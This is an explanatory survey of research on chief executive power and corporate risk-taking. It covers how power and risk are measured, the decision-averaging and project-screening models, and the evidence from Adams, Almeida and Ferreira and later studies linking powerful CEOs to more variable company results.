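# Chief Executive Power, Overconfidence and Corporate Risk-Taking: The Evidence and What It Implies for Frontier AI Developers

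## What CEO power and corporate risk-taking mean and how they are measured

CEO power is a chief executive's ability to get the decisions they want despite opposition from other executives or the board. Researchers in finance and management have long asked whether companies with powerful CEOs take more risk and have more extreme results than others. Much of the evidence comes from large, publicly traded American companies. The same questions arise for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

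Three claims about powerful chief executives are easily confused: that they make company results more variable, that they make those results worse on average, and that they do more harm to people outside the company. Any one of these can be true while the others are false, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Who decides in a company

Shareholders own the company and elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, who runs the business with a small senior team. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023) is a non-binding standard that many governments use as a benchmark. Under this standard, the board also oversees the chief executive, replaces him or her when necessary, and decides what types and degree of risk the company will accept in pursuit of its goals. Some countries split the work between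 a supervisory board and a management board. Elsewhere, a single board may include both executives ("insiders") and outside directors, and one person can then be both chief executive and chair, an arrangement known as duality. The OECD regards separating the two posts as good practice because it can help the board make decisions independently of management.

A large company has many officers below the board, but only a few set policy. The management scholar Sydney Finkelstein studied this small group in *Power in Top Management Teams* (1991), and most later work on the "top team" does the same.

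At each step, somebody hands decisions to somebody else who may want different things. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, called this an agency relationship, in which one party (the principal) engages another (the agent) to perform a service and delegates some authority to decide. The agency problem is the conflict that arises when managers pursue their own interests instead of the owners'. The paper opens with a passage from 1776 in which Adam Smith doubted that directors would watch over other people's money as anxiously as partners watch over their own.

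They also divided the cost of the problem into three parts. Owners spend money on monitoring, such as audits and budget limits. Managers spend money on "bonding", which means guaranteeing that they will not act against the owners. Even then, what managers do differs somewhat from what would serve the owners best, and the money value of that difference is the "residual loss".

CEO power is different from the agency problem, which is a conflict of interest between the chief executive and the shareholders. A chief executive who overrules everyone else can make an enormous mistake even while wanting exactly what the shareholders want. A watchful board may prevent a self-serving chief executive from acting against the shareholders' interests.

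### Turning power into a number

Researchers measure a chief executive's power through proxies because company accounts don't record it. Most start from Finkelstein's 1992 scheme, which distinguishes four sources of power among top managers. Structural power comes from formal position. Ownership power comes from holding shares or from a tie to the company's founding. Expert power comes from knowing the business and dealing with its problems, and prestige power comes from standing among people outside the company.

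Brahma and Economou (2023), in *CEO power and corporate strategies*, reviewed 131 papers and found that most of them use these four sources but measure them differently. The table lists the most common measures of each source and one rarer measure, sole insider status, that matters for later debates.

| Source of power | Measure | Usual coding | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Duality | 1 if the CEO also chairs the board, otherwise 0 | 90 |
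| Structural | CEO pay slice | CEO's share of the total pay of the top five executives | 33 |
| Structural | Sole insider | 1 if no other executive sits on the board | 13 |
| Ownership | Share ownership | Percentage of the company's shares that the CEO holds | 53 |
| Ownership | Founder-CEO | 1 if the CEO is a founder (some studies add the founder's relatives) | 40 |
| Expert | Tenure | Years in the post | 75 |
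| Prestige | Outside directorships or network | Often the number of other boards on which the CEO sits | 16 |
| Prestige | Education | Often 1 if the CEO attended an elite university | 14 |

A chief executive who also chairs the board gains power by helping to decide what it discusses. Shares bring votes in director elections, though the percentage of shares understates a founder's control where dual-class shares give some holders extra votes. A long-serving chief executive accumulates contacts and information, and can limit how much of that information reaches the board. Prestige is supposed to make outside directors less likely to ask hard questions.

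Even a yes-or-no measure, such as whether a chief executive is a founder, takes work to construct. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) identified founders at 336 large American companies. They ruled out chief executives whose companies had been incorporated for at least 64 years, and those who had joined four or more years after incorporation. For the rest, they searched annual reports, shareholder documents and the internet. They also counted as a founder anyone who was running a business when its parent company spun it off. By these rules, a founder was in charge in 9% of firm-years (a firm-year is one company observed for one year).

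The chief executive was the only insider on the board in 29% of firm-years, and experts disagree about whether this indicates more power or less. Adams and colleagues treat it as a sign of power, since no other executive on the board shares in the top decisions. Agency theorists tend to see it as a limit on power, because the other directors are outsiders, who should monitor the chief executive more closely. Adams and colleagues support their view with a 1988 survey by Finkelstein, in which 444 managers at 102 companies rated one another's influence on strategy. Managers with board seats scored higher than those without, even when chief executives were excluded. Board seats therefore seem to go with influence, but the survey does not settle whether chief executives lose influence when colleagues gain it.

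The CEO pay slice is meant to capture power that job titles don't show. It is the chief executive's share of the total pay of a company's five best-paid executives, counting salary, bonus, share grants, the estimated value of stock options and other pay. If the five earn $20 million together and the chief executive earns $7 million of it, the slice is 35%. In *The CEO Pay Slice*, Bebchuk, Cremers and Peyer (2010) found that same average across 2,015 companies for 1993–2004, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 11.4 percentage points. Because the measure compares people within one company, a company that pays all its executives lavishly does not look like one with a dominant boss.

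But a large slice can also have innocent explanations. The chief executive may be worth more than the other executives, or the company may be using high pay for the top job to motivate the people competing for it. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore distinguish the slice that would suit a given company from any excess that the chief executive extracts through influence, but researchers observe only the total. In the same data, duality and sole insider status together explained only 0.9% of the variation in the pay slice. Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that the slice captures something the titles miss, but the figure fits equally well with the slice capturing something other than power.

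No single measure convinces everybody, so 64 of the studies that Brahma and Economou reviewed combine several into an index. The simplest kind is a sum. Adams and colleagues gave a CEO one point for being a founder, one for being the sole insider and one for concentrated titles (chair and president together, or chair of a company with no president or chief operating officer). The highest correlation between any two of these measures was only 0.19, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The index can still be valid if each item is a separate route to power, but a founder with a separate chair can get the same score as a hired manager who holds all the titles, though the two have little in common.

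Whether CEO power appears to raise or lower risk can depend on how power is measured. Brahma and Economou report a 2021 study by Zou and colleagues in which formal power raised a company's risk and informal power lowered it.

### Three families of risk measure

"Risk-taking", like "power", is a loose label. Some studies measure risky policies, namely how much a company borrows, how much it spends on research and how readily it buys other companies. Debt is risky because interest is due whether or not the company makes a profit, and research is risky because it may produce nothing. Typical measures are long-term debt divided by assets and research spending divided by sales. These are imperfect measures of a company's choices, since it may borrow little because its chief executive is cautious or because lenders refuse. Acquisitions need particular care because the number or size of deals indicates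 appetite for risk, whereas the share price reaction to a deal indicates whether investors think it is a good one.

Other studies measure performance variability, which is how widely results spread, regardless of their average. The results may be share returns, profits as a percentage of assets, or Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets. Variability can be measured across companies or within one company over time, and the two measures can differ. If five of ten dominant chief executives delivered consistently good results and the other five consistently poor ones, variability would be high across the companies but low within each.

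With share returns, researchers usually want to strip out whatever moved the whole market, which no chief executive controls. A common way is to write

share return = β × market return + remainder

where β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market. If β is 1.2 and the market rises 2% in a month, the share should rise 2.4%; if it rises 5%, the remainder is 2.6 points. The spread of these remainders is the company's idiosyncratic risk, the part of a share's ups and downs that is specific to the company.

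A wide spread of returns is not necessarily a bad result. Suppose that over five years Company A earns 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8% on its assets, while Company B earns −14, −4, 6, 16 and 26%. Both average 6%, but the standard deviation is about 1.4 points for A and 14.1 for B. An investor with small stakes in a hundred companies like B, whose good and bad years fell at different times, would earn a fairly steady 6%. But a bank that had lent to B would gain nothing extra from the year at 26% and might lose its loan after the year at −14%. And if A earned its steady profits by discharging waste into a river, neither the average nor the standard deviation would reflect the harm.

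The remaining family of measures concerns tail risk, the chance of very large losses, such as those from share price crashes, bankruptcies and other outright failures. Standard deviation is a poor guide to tail risk because it treats gains and losses of equal size alike. A drug company that loses a little in most years and occasionally makes a very large profit can have the same standard deviation as an insurer that earns a little in most years and occasionally suffers a loss that threatens to bankrupt it.

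Large losses are also rare, and companies that suffer them tend to disappear from the data. Adams and colleagues traced members of the 1998 Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, back to 1992, so a company that collapsed in between may never have entered the sample. They argue that this works against their hypothesis, because the most variable companies are the most likely to drop out. The missing companies are a more serious problem for research on failure itself.

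### What the measures miss

*CEO Power* (Ozgen, Mooney and Zhou, 2025) examines 580 articles and names four pressing problems: unclear concepts, varied measures and methods, too little attention to differences between countries, and neglect of how changes in corporate governance have affected CEO power.

It is unclear what a chief executive's tenure measures. According to the review *CEO tenure*, researchers have used it to represent skill and knowledge, conservatism and rigidity, and power. If companies with long-serving chief executives take fewer risks, any of these could be the reason. Researchers also disagree about which type of power some measures represent. Brahma and Economou found tenure classified under both structural and expert power, and sole insider status under both structural power and prestige.

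Executives gain power in different ways in different countries, which affects how it should be measured. *Top Management Team Power in China* relates its measure for listed Chinese companies to Finkelstein's four sources of power and to three more that are relevant in Asia, including political connections. A study that codes only board titles would miss political connections.

Changes in governance have affected duality, the most popular measure, more than any other. In the 1992–1999 sample that Adams and colleagues used, the chief executive chaired the board in 86% of firm-years, so duality did little to distinguish companies. Boards have since moved steadily away from it. Anderson, Thornton and Daum (2025) found in *2025 U.S. Board Index* that 61% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, now separate the posts, up from 27% in 2004. Tonello (2026), using a slightly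 different count, reports in *CEO/Chair Leadership* that 42% of the S&P 500 and 34% of the Russell 3000, a much broader index, had duality in 2025.

New chief executives rarely become board chair immediately. This happened in 3 of 65 S&P 500 successions in 2025, according to Tonello. Someone who holds both posts has therefore usually been chief executive for some time, so duality may partly reflect past success. Many companies that combine the posts also point to a lead independent director, an outsider who organises the other outside directors, as a counterweight. The usual coding still gives these companies a 1 for duality.

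Nearly all of these measures miss informal deference. Power, by definition, matters when people disagree, but public documents list titles, shares and pay, and seldom show who objected to a plan and lost. A board may defer to a chief executive who neither chairs it nor owns many shares, because directors admire the executive's record or owe him or her their seats. A chief executive with every title may still face colleagues who push back.

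Another way to measure power is to ask executives who holds it. *Power Relationships Among Top Managers* (2006) surveyed top managers in 51 hospitals about power in their own teams. The chief executive was almost always the most powerful member, but no team consisted of a dominant chief executive and powerless colleagues. Such surveys match the definition of power more closely than a list of titles does, but they are hard to repeat across thousands of companies and depend on executives being candid about a boss who can dismiss them.

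## Why concentrated decisions can produce extreme results, or cautious ones

Executives misjudge which products will sell or what a rival company is worth. When several of them share a decision, one person's excessive optimism can offset another's excessive caution, but nobody offsets the errors of an executive who decides alone. Adams and colleagues based their study on this idea. They expected companies whose chief executives make the main decisions to make both very good and very bad ones more often, and their performance to vary more as a result.

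Agency theory, they point out, gives no general reason for power to make results more variable. It may even suggest that managers have less power in unpredictable businesses, because the owners have reason to control them more tightly.

### Averaging opinions

Suppose a company must decide how much to spend on a factory, and some amount would be best given what anyone could know about demand. Each executive's estimate of that amount has an error that averages zero over many decisions, with a standard deviation, s, that is the same for every executive. Any two executives' errors have a correlation r, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The company spends a weighted average of the estimates. Each executive's weight, w, is their share of influence, and the weights add up to 1.

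The variance of the company's error (the square of its standard deviation) has two parts. The executives taken singly contribute s²Σw², where Σw² is the sum of the squared weights. Pairs of executives contribute rs²(1 − Σw²), because the weights add up to 1 and so the products of different executives' weights add up to 1 − Σw². Together these give

variance of the company's error = s²[r + (1 − r)Σw²]

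If five executives make unrelated errors and have equal weights of 0.2, Σw² is 0.2 and the company's error has a standard deviation of 0.45s. If the CEO has a weight of 0.8 and the other four have 0.05 each, Σw² is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.81s. But executives who came up through the same industry and read the same reports will share many mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.77s with equal weights and 0.91s with the dominant CEO. Sharing power reduces error much less in a like-minded team because averaging cannot remove a mistake that everyone makes.

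The weights have the greatest effect on how often very large errors occur. If errors are unrelated and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), five equally weighted executives will miss the best amount by more than 2s about once in 130,000 decisions, while a group with the dominant CEO will do so about once in 76. At r = 0.5, the rates are roughly 1 in 100 for the equally weighted group and 1 in 36 for the group with the dominant CEO.

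Larger errors can produce extreme results in both directions. An oversized factory loses money in an ordinary year but can make a very large profit if demand booms. The effect of larger errors on average results depends on how costs grow with the size of the error. If overspending and underspending cancel out in the accounts over time, the average does not change. If doubling an error quadruples its cost, the dominant CEO's errors cost over three times as much on average as the equal team's when r = 0.

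The formula also assumes that all five executives judge equally well. If the CEO's errors are typically half the size of the others', and all errors are unrelated, then equal weights and a CEO weight of 0.8 both give a standard deviation of 0.41s. In that case, concentrating power makes the company no more erratic. A board that has found an unusually good judge may therefore have a sound reason to defer to that person, though it is difficult for the board to know that it has found one.

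### Groups that do not moderate

The averaging argument assumes that people in meetings settle on the average of their views. Adams and colleagues cite experiments from the 1960s in which a group's judgement matched the average of its members' earlier judgements, even when the members reached agreement by discussion. They also cite work on "risky shift", in which groups make riskier choices than their members would alone, and "group polarisation", in which discussion pushes a group further in the direction its members already leaned. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term "groupthink" for what happens when the wish to agree suppresses doubt in a close-knit group.

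As a rough illustration, if errors in the five-executive example are unrelated, discussion would have to magnify the equal team's average error by about 80% before that team did as badly as the one with a dominant CEO. With r = 0.5, an increase of about 17% would be enough. Polarisation is therefore a more serious objection where colleagues already think alike.

Groupthink can also make power look more widely shared than it is. If four executives repeat the CEO's estimate instead of giving their own, the CEO's real weight in the decision is close to 1, even if the group formally votes.

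Adams and colleagues doubt that these findings bear directly on their hypothesis, because the psychologists mean something different by risk. A group that reliably picked the bolder of two options would be taking more risk in their sense, but its choices might be predictable.

### Approving and rejecting projects

Executives cannot average their views on a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a rival. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) models decisions of this kind. A "screener" examines each proposal, and sometimes rejects a good project or passes a bad one. Two screeners can work in series, where a project needs both approvals, or in parallel, where it needs only one.

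Suppose one screener passes 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If two such screeners make independent mistakes and both must approve, they pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of good projects and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bad ones. If one approval is enough, a project is stopped only when both reject it, so 96% of good projects and 51% of bad ones go ahead.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the analysis to committees in which a project needs a set number of votes. The table adds a five-member committee that decides by majority vote. Its last two columns assume that half of all proposals are good, and that a good project earns $10 million, a bad one loses $10 million and a rejected one earns nothing.

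| Who must approve | Good projects passed | Bad projects passed | Average result per proposal | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two screeners | 64% | 9% | $2.75m | $5.4m |
| At least three of five | 94% | 16% | $3.90m | $6.3m |
| One screener | 80% | 30% | $2.50m | $7.0m |
| Either of two screeners | 96% | 51% | $2.25m | $8.3m |

Requiring a second approval narrows the spread of results, partly by blocking good projects. The majority vote of five rejects fewer good projects and accepts fewer bad ones than a single screener does, but it takes up five people's time, and such evaluation costs are central to Sah and Stiglitz's theory. Requiring all five to agree would pass almost no bad projects, but only 33% of good ones.

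The rule that earns the most on average depends on how many proposals are good and how much the bad ones lose, while the ranking by spread is much more stable. If 80% of proposals were good, two screeners who could each approve alone would earn $6.7 million per proposal, against $4.9 million for two who had to agree. If half were good but each bad project lost $30 million, two who had to agree would still earn $1.85 million per proposal, while a single screener would lose $0.5 million and two who could each approve alone would lose $2.85 million. These figures leave out losses to people outside the company, so where a failed project would harm outsiders, the rule that earns the company most may approve too many projects.

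Screeners may also behave differently when someone else is checking. In the 1985 model, each sets a bar that projects must clear, and screeners working in series set a lower bar because each project must also get past the other. If both relaxed until each passed 90% of good projects and 45% of bad ones, together they would pass 81% and 20%. That is still better than one strict screener, but it lets through more than twice as many bad projects as before. Allowing for this adjustment reversed one of Sah and Stiglitz's results. With fixed error rates, a poorer mix of proposals strengthened the case for requiring both approvals. But in a worked example where screeners chose their bars, letting either one approve a project was more profitable whenever fewer than half the proposals were good.

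### Replacing a check or adding a veto

Adams and colleagues use these models to predict that powerful chief executives make results more variable. They treat giving one person more power as equivalent to having fewer people decide. In the table, the standard deviation rises from $5.4 million to $7.0 million when a company that needed two approvals starts to need only the CEO's.

Gong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CEO Power and Dispersion of Acquirer Returns*, start from the same theory but predict the opposite. In their account of acquisitions, the board would approve any deal with a positive expected value, but a powerful CEO applies an additional test before a deal can go ahead. With two screeners in series instead of one, the standard deviation falls from $7.0 million to $5.4 million.

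The disagreement is about what power lets a chief executive do. A chief executive who can push a deal past reluctant directors takes over their job of screening proposals, while one who can bury proposals before the board sees them, but still needs its consent for the rest, adds a veto to the board's. Many powerful chief executives presumably do both, which leaves the company with a single screener whatever the size of its board. CEO power is usually defined as getting one's way despite opposition, which fits replacing the board better than adding a veto, but it is hard to tell from titles and pay which of the two a given chief executive can do.

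What happens when nobody acts also matters. Sah and Stiglitz showed that a project that goes ahead unless both screeners veto it is as likely to proceed as one that either screener can approve alone. So if a board learns of a project only after work has begun, and needs the chief executive's agreement to stop it, the chief executive can in practice go ahead alone even though the board has a vote.

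### Choosing the other managers

Chief executives also influence later decisions through the people they appoint. *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1991) models organisations in which each boss chooses a successor and all the subordinates, and good managers recognise talent better than bad ones do. If a good boss appoints a good manager 90% of the time and a bad boss does so 30% of the time, 75% of managers will be good in the long run, whether one boss fills two posts or two bosses fill one each.

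The average quality of the managers is the same with one boss or two, but a single boss is twice as likely to produce two bad managers. Two separate bosses produce two good managers 56% of the time and two bad ones 6% of the time, compared with 63% and 13% for a single boss.

Centralised appointments can raise or lower average output, depending on how much each additional good manager adds. If one competent person is enough to catch most blunders, centralised appointments lower average output, because the first good manager is worth more than the second. They raise it if a project succeeds only when everyone involved is competent. A boss who chooses like-minded people also raises r in the averaging formula, so adding more of them to the discussion achieves less.

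### How much choice the company has

Concentrated decision-making matters only if the company has real choices to make. Management scholars long disagreed about whether executives affect results, since some thought that competition, regulation and habit leave them little room to choose. In 1987 Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein proposed that executives' effect depends on managerial discretion, the freedom their industry, company and board allow them.

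Hutzschenreuter and Kleindienst (2013), in *(How) Does discretion change over time?*, describe managerial discretion as the overlap between the options a manager is aware of and those that powerful parties would accept. Suppose a chief executive wants to get rid of a struggling division and can think of selling it, listing it on the stock market, putting it into a joint venture or closing it. If lenders would block the joint venture and the board would reject closure, only the sale and the listing remain. Other options the board would accept don't widen the choice unless the chief executive has thought of them.

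Power differs from discretion. The head of a tightly regulated utility may dominate every colleague and still have little to decide. Adams and colleagues combine discretion with the psychologist Walter Mischel's notion of a "weak situation", in which circumstances do not dictate a choice and people's decisions vary widely. They argue that top managers usually work in weak situations, so a powerful CEO's personal opinions affect results more directly.

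A simple extension of the averaging formula adds discretion:

variance of results = v² + d² × (variance of the company's error)

Here v is the standard deviation of results due to events that no executive controls, and d runs from 0 (decisions do not affect results) to 1 (errors pass fully into results). Suppose v is 2s, executives' errors are unrelated, and they have full discretion (d = 1). Moving from five equal executives to a CEO weight of 0.8 then widens the spread of results by only about 5%, even though the spread of decision errors rises by 80%. With d = 0.5, results widen by about 1%. The effect is therefore likely to be small in most industries and easier to find where executives have the most freedom.

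### Why a powerful chief executive might avoid risk

Another group of theories, based on the agency problem, concerns motives rather than mistakes. Gormley and Matsa (2014), in *Playing it Safe?*, distinguish three ways managers' wishes can differ from shareholders'. Managers may want to build empires by enlarging the company for their own benefit, to avoid effort, or to avoid risks that shareholders with many other investments would gladly take. A manager with enough power to ignore the shareholders can do any of these, but only empire-building seems likely to make the company bolder.

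Managers who avoid effort can reduce risk as a side effect. Closing an old plant means a fight with the workforce, and opening a new one means years of work. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, observed fewer closures and fewer openings after American states made hostile takeovers harder, and suggested that secure managers may prefer to avoid both. Caution can also be deliberate and take effort. A chief executive may work hard to buy a steady business in an unrelated industry because its profits will protect the company, and the chief executive's job, in a bad year.

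Career worries are one reason managers may be cautious. The public can see a failed acquisition, but hardly anyone notices the profit a company missed by not attempting a deal. Hirshleifer and Thakor (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt*, showed that managers who want to build a reputation will favour relatively safe projects. This caution suits the company's lenders, who gain nothing from a spectacular success. Shareholders in a company with risky debt may prefer riskier projects, since they keep the gains while lenders bear part of the losses.

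Gong and colleagues turn career worries into a rule for approving a deal. The company goes ahead if

μ − p[ασ² + kΦ(−μ/σ)] ≥ 0

where μ is the deal's expected value, σ its standard deviation and p the CEO's power, from 0 to 1. The CEO's dislike of variance is α, the personal cost of a failure is k, and Φ(−μ/σ) is the probability that the deal loses money. Take two deals that each have an expected value of $10 million, one with a standard deviation of $10 million and the other of $50 million. Their chances of making a loss are 16% and 42%. Set α at zero and k at $40 million. With p = 0.3 both deals pass. With p = 0.8 the safer deal still passes, but the riskier one scores −$3.5 million and the company turns it down, although shareholders with varied investments would want it.

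The model is weak in assuming that k stays the same as p rises. A powerful chief executive is usually harder to dismiss, so he or she should lose less from failure. If k fell from $40 million to $10 million as p rose from 0.3 to 0.8, the riskier deal's score would rise from $5.0 million to $6.6 million, and a more powerful chief executive would be more willing to gamble. The model also assumes that each deal's expected value is known, which rules out the errors of judgement on which the averaging formula is based.

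Career worries can even encourage risk. According to *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking*, the argument for caution, which goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström, assumes that managers know no more about their own ability than their employers do. Managers who do know more may choose risky projects to show confidence.

Ownership is a separate reason for caution. A gamble with an even chance of doubling a company's value or wiping out 80% of it is worth taking on average. An investor with 1% of their wealth in the company would end up with 101% or 99.2% of their original wealth, while a founder with 90% invested would end up with 190% or 28%. Gormley and Matsa therefore warn that a larger shareholding, a standard way to discourage laziness, can make excessive caution worse. Founders who control the votes need not fear dismissal, which weakens the career argument for caution, but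 they still have a great deal to lose if most of their money is in the company.

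## Evidence that powerful CEOs go with more variable performance

If concentrated decisions lead to extreme results, companies with powerful chief executives should be common among both the best and the worst performers. Adams and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the top and bottom fifths of their companies on the three-point power index, with 69 companies in each group. They calculated each company's average monthly share return for 1992–1999, minus the return predicted by its sensitivity to the market. The standard deviation of these adjusted averages was 1.4 percentage points in the high-power group and 0.7 in the low-power group.

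This comparison doesn't account for other differences between the two groups. Founders tend to run younger companies, for example, and young companies have volatile share prices whoever is in charge. Adams and colleagues therefore spent most of the paper trying to separate the effect of power from the effects of these other differences.

### Measuring the unexplained part of returns

Their main test has two steps. They first stripped market movements out of each company's monthly return, leaving the unexplained part. They then dropped the plus or minus sign, so that a surprise gain and a surprise loss of the same size counted equally, and fitted the equation

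size of unexplained return = a + b₁ × founder + b₂ × sole insider + b₃ × concentrated titles + controls + error

Each measure of power is 1 or 0, so b₁ is how much larger surprises are under a founder-CEO than under a similar chief executive who is not a founder. The controls include the company's size, age, debt, industry and number of business lines, and the chief executive's tenure and shareholding. The sample excludes utilities and financial companies.

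The average unexplained return was 6.5 percentage points a month. It was 1.2 points (18.5%) larger under a founder-CEO and 0.3 points (4.6%) larger where the chief executive was the only insider on the board. The sole-insider effect was as large as the effect of a company being about 22 years younger. Holding several titles made almost no difference by itself.

The founder estimate holds shareholdings constant, but shares are also a source of power. Returns were more variable where chief executives owned more of the company, up to a stake of about 21%. Above that, larger stakes went with less variable returns. By these estimates, surprises under a founder with a 10% stake would be 2.4 points larger than under a hired chief executive with no shares, twice the effect of founder status alone. This does not fit well with the theory that executives with a lot of their own money in the company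 avoid risk.

Performance could vary widely across companies with powerful CEOs even if those CEOs didn't make erratic decisions. Some people may become powerful because they are very good at running companies, and others because they are very good at office politics. The first group's companies would then do consistently well and the second group's consistently badly. To test this explanation, Adams and colleagues calculated how much each company's own results varied over the eight years. Companies run by a founder had monthly share returns about 22% more volatile than average.

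| Measure of power | Unexplained monthly return (average 6.5 points) | Company's own monthly volatility (average 9.4 points) | Company's own variability in return on assets (average 3.2 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder-CEO | +1.2 | +2.1 | +1.3* |
| Sole insider | +0.3 | +0.7* | +1.0* |
| Concentrated titles | +0.1* | +0.5* | +0.9* |

*Not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The results on each company's own variability count against the office-politics explanation, but they still come from comparing different companies. A founder-led company might be volatile for a reason the controls miss, such as an unproven product. Adams and colleagues could not usefully compare the same company before and after a change in CEO power, because in about 80% of cases none of their three measures of power changed from one year to the next.

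The size of the founder effect also suggests that founder status involves more than concentrated power. In the earlier example of five executives with unrelated errors, raising the CEO's weight from 0.2 to 0.8 would make results 22% more variable only if luck and outside events affected results less than one executive's typical error. That seems unlikely for share prices, which respond to interest rates, competitors and much else.

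Adams and colleagues found no evidence that companies with powerful chief executives performed worse on average. This is a fair summary of their three measures of power taken together, but the results differ between them. Companies with founder-CEOs had higher profits and market values, while concentrating titles in the chief executive was not clearly linked to either. Companies whose chief executive was the sole insider had higher market values, but their return on assets was 1.2 percentage points lower, against an average of 5.4%. None of the tests measured harm to people outside the company.

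### Where executives have more choice

Adams and colleagues also tested whether power matters more where managers have more discretion. They used ratings by Donald Hambrick and Eric Abrahamson, who had asked academic experts to rate 17 industries and then extended the ratings to 53 more using measurable features of each industry. Adams and colleagues compared the top 40% of industries, which included industrial machinery, with the bottom 40%, which included petroleum products.

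CEO power had almost no effect on the variability of share returns in low-discretion industries. The effect of a founder-CEO on monthly surprises was 1.8 percentage points greater in high-discretion industries than in low-discretion ones. The corresponding differences were 1.3 points for CEOs who were the only insider on the board and 0.4 points for CEOs with concentrated titles, though the 0.4-point difference was only marginally significant.

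The experts may have rated some industries as high-discretion simply because results there were volatile. Adams and colleagues reply that this would explain why volatility differs between industries, but not why the effect of power does. That reply is incomplete, because a fixed percentage effect adds more points where volatility is already high. Suppose typical surprises are 5 points in low-discretion industries and 8 in high-discretion ones. If founders made surprises 18.5% larger everywhere, they would add 0.9 points in the first group and 1.5 in the second. That gap of 0.6 points is only a third of the gap Adams and colleagues found, so the effect of power probably does depend on discretion.

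Performance was no more variable in companies where the chief executive helped to choose new directors, although this is a likely source of power. Chief executives had this role in 40% of firm-years, either because they sat on the nominating committee or because the company had none. Adams and colleagues suggest that committees may consult the chief executive anyway, so membership may reveal little about influence. They also suggest that boards may leave most decisions to management, in which case power over fellow executives would matter more than power over directors.

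### Whether power causes the variability

Extreme results could also lead to changes in power. A board may give a successful chief executive more authority, or concentrate authority after a disaster so that the company can act quickly. Adams and colleagues checked which came first, counting returns in the top or bottom 15% as extreme. Extreme returns were more likely after a chief executive became the sole insider. They did not make a chief executive more likely to become the sole insider, and if anything made it slightly less likely.

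This timing test supports a causal effect only for sole insider status, which changed in 16% of firm-years. It found no significant effect for concentrated titles, which changed in 7% of firm-years, or for founder status, which changed in 1%. The test can also mislead if companies anticipate problems. For example, an executive might leave the board because of a dispute over strategy that later affects the share price.

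For founders, Adams and colleagues used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a founder is in charge but are otherwise unrelated to volatility. One was whether the founder had died before the sample began, since a dead founder cannot be chief executive. The other was the number of founders, since a company with more founders has more candidates for the job. When they used only the differences in founder status predicted by these two variables, the estimated effect on monthly volatility rose from 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points.

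Average volatility was 9.4 points, so the new estimate implies that having a founder in charge nearly doubles it. The five-executive example cannot produce an effect that large. Even in that example, decision errors grow by only 80%, and volatility would grow by less because other events also move share prices.

Adams and colleagues suggest that the estimate rose because volatile results tend to weaken chief executives, which would make the simpler comparison understate the true effect. The estimate may also have risen because the instruments are related to volatility in other ways. Companies whose founders have died are usually older. The analysis controls for age but assumes that each additional year has the same effect, whereas volatility may fall far more between a company's 10th and 20th years than between its 80th and 90th. The number of founders is also a doubtful instrument, because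 several founders may share power among themselves.

Even a small connection of this kind can distort the answer badly. Suppose a founder's death lowers the chance that a founder is in charge by 10 percentage points, and volatility is 0.89 points lower in companies whose founders have died. The method divides 0.89 by 0.10 to get an effect of 8.9 points. But if 0.68 of the 0.89 points came from the companies' maturity, the true effect would be only 2.1. Adams and colleagues left the detailed results out of the paper but reported that both instruments predicted founder status at better than the 5% level. Economists now usually ask for much stronger instruments than that. The larger estimate is therefore weak evidence, and the 22% difference is best treated as an association.

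Adams and colleagues expected their sample of surviving companies to understate the effect of power, but it could overstate the effect for founders. An old company could be on the 1998 list simply because it had stayed large, while a company young enough to have its founder in charge had usually grown very fast, and fast-growing companies tend to have volatile shares. The sample would also make founders' average results look too good, because it leaves out young companies that never grew large.

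### Larger boards and steadier results

*Board size and the variability of corporate performance* (Cheng, 2008) found that companies with larger boards had less variable share returns, profits and market values. Measures that investors do not set directly, such as accruals (the part of reported profit that does not come from cash received or paid in the period), also varied less, and analysts forecast these companies' results more accurately. Cheng argues that a larger board has to compromise more to reach agreement, so its decisions are less extreme. This suggests that the board matters too, although Adams and colleagues suspected that power over the board matters less than power over other executives.

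Companies with larger boards also had lower and less variable research spending, and they restructured and made acquisitions less often. This suggests that they avoided some bold projects, as Sah and Stiglitz's models predict when a project needs more approvals. If larger boards only averaged out errors, companies' spending would be less erratic but not necessarily lower.

Board size is an indirect measure of CEO power. A chief executive may find it harder to persuade 15 directors than 7, but may also find a large board easier to dominate, because each director has less time to speak and less reason to prepare. It is also uncertain whether board size itself affects how variable performance is, because large, stable companies tend to have large boards, and companies in fast-changing businesses may keep theirs small so that they can decide quickly.

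### Unusual strategies and powerful boards

Neither of these studies examines strategy in much detail. Tang, Crossan and Rowe (2011) did so in *Dominant CEO, Deviant Strategy, and Extreme Performance*. They studied 51 listed American computer companies from 1997 to 2003, each with only one line of business, which made strategies easier to compare. They called a chief executive dominant if he or she was very powerful relative to the other top executives. Companies with dominant chief executives tended to choose strategies unlike the rest of the industry's and to have more extreme results, both big wins and big losses.

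A company that copies its rivals will usually earn roughly what they earn, while one that departs from them may do much better or much worse. Because the study covers a single industry, its result can't be explained by powerful chief executives working in more volatile industries. But executives at computer companies have unusually wide discretion, and the study period included the dot-com boom and collapse, so the effect may be larger than in other industries or periods. Causation might also run the other way, if companies that already had unusual strategies chose forceful leaders to carry them out.

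Tang and colleagues found that a powerful board changed the link between dominant chief executives and variable performance. *Megalomaniac CEOs*, a 2011 press release about the study, describes dominant chief executives as risky for a company. In it, Tang and colleagues say that powerful boards limit the downside "while leaving the upside potential relatively open", and suggest that a dominant chief executive with a powerful board may be an ideal combination.

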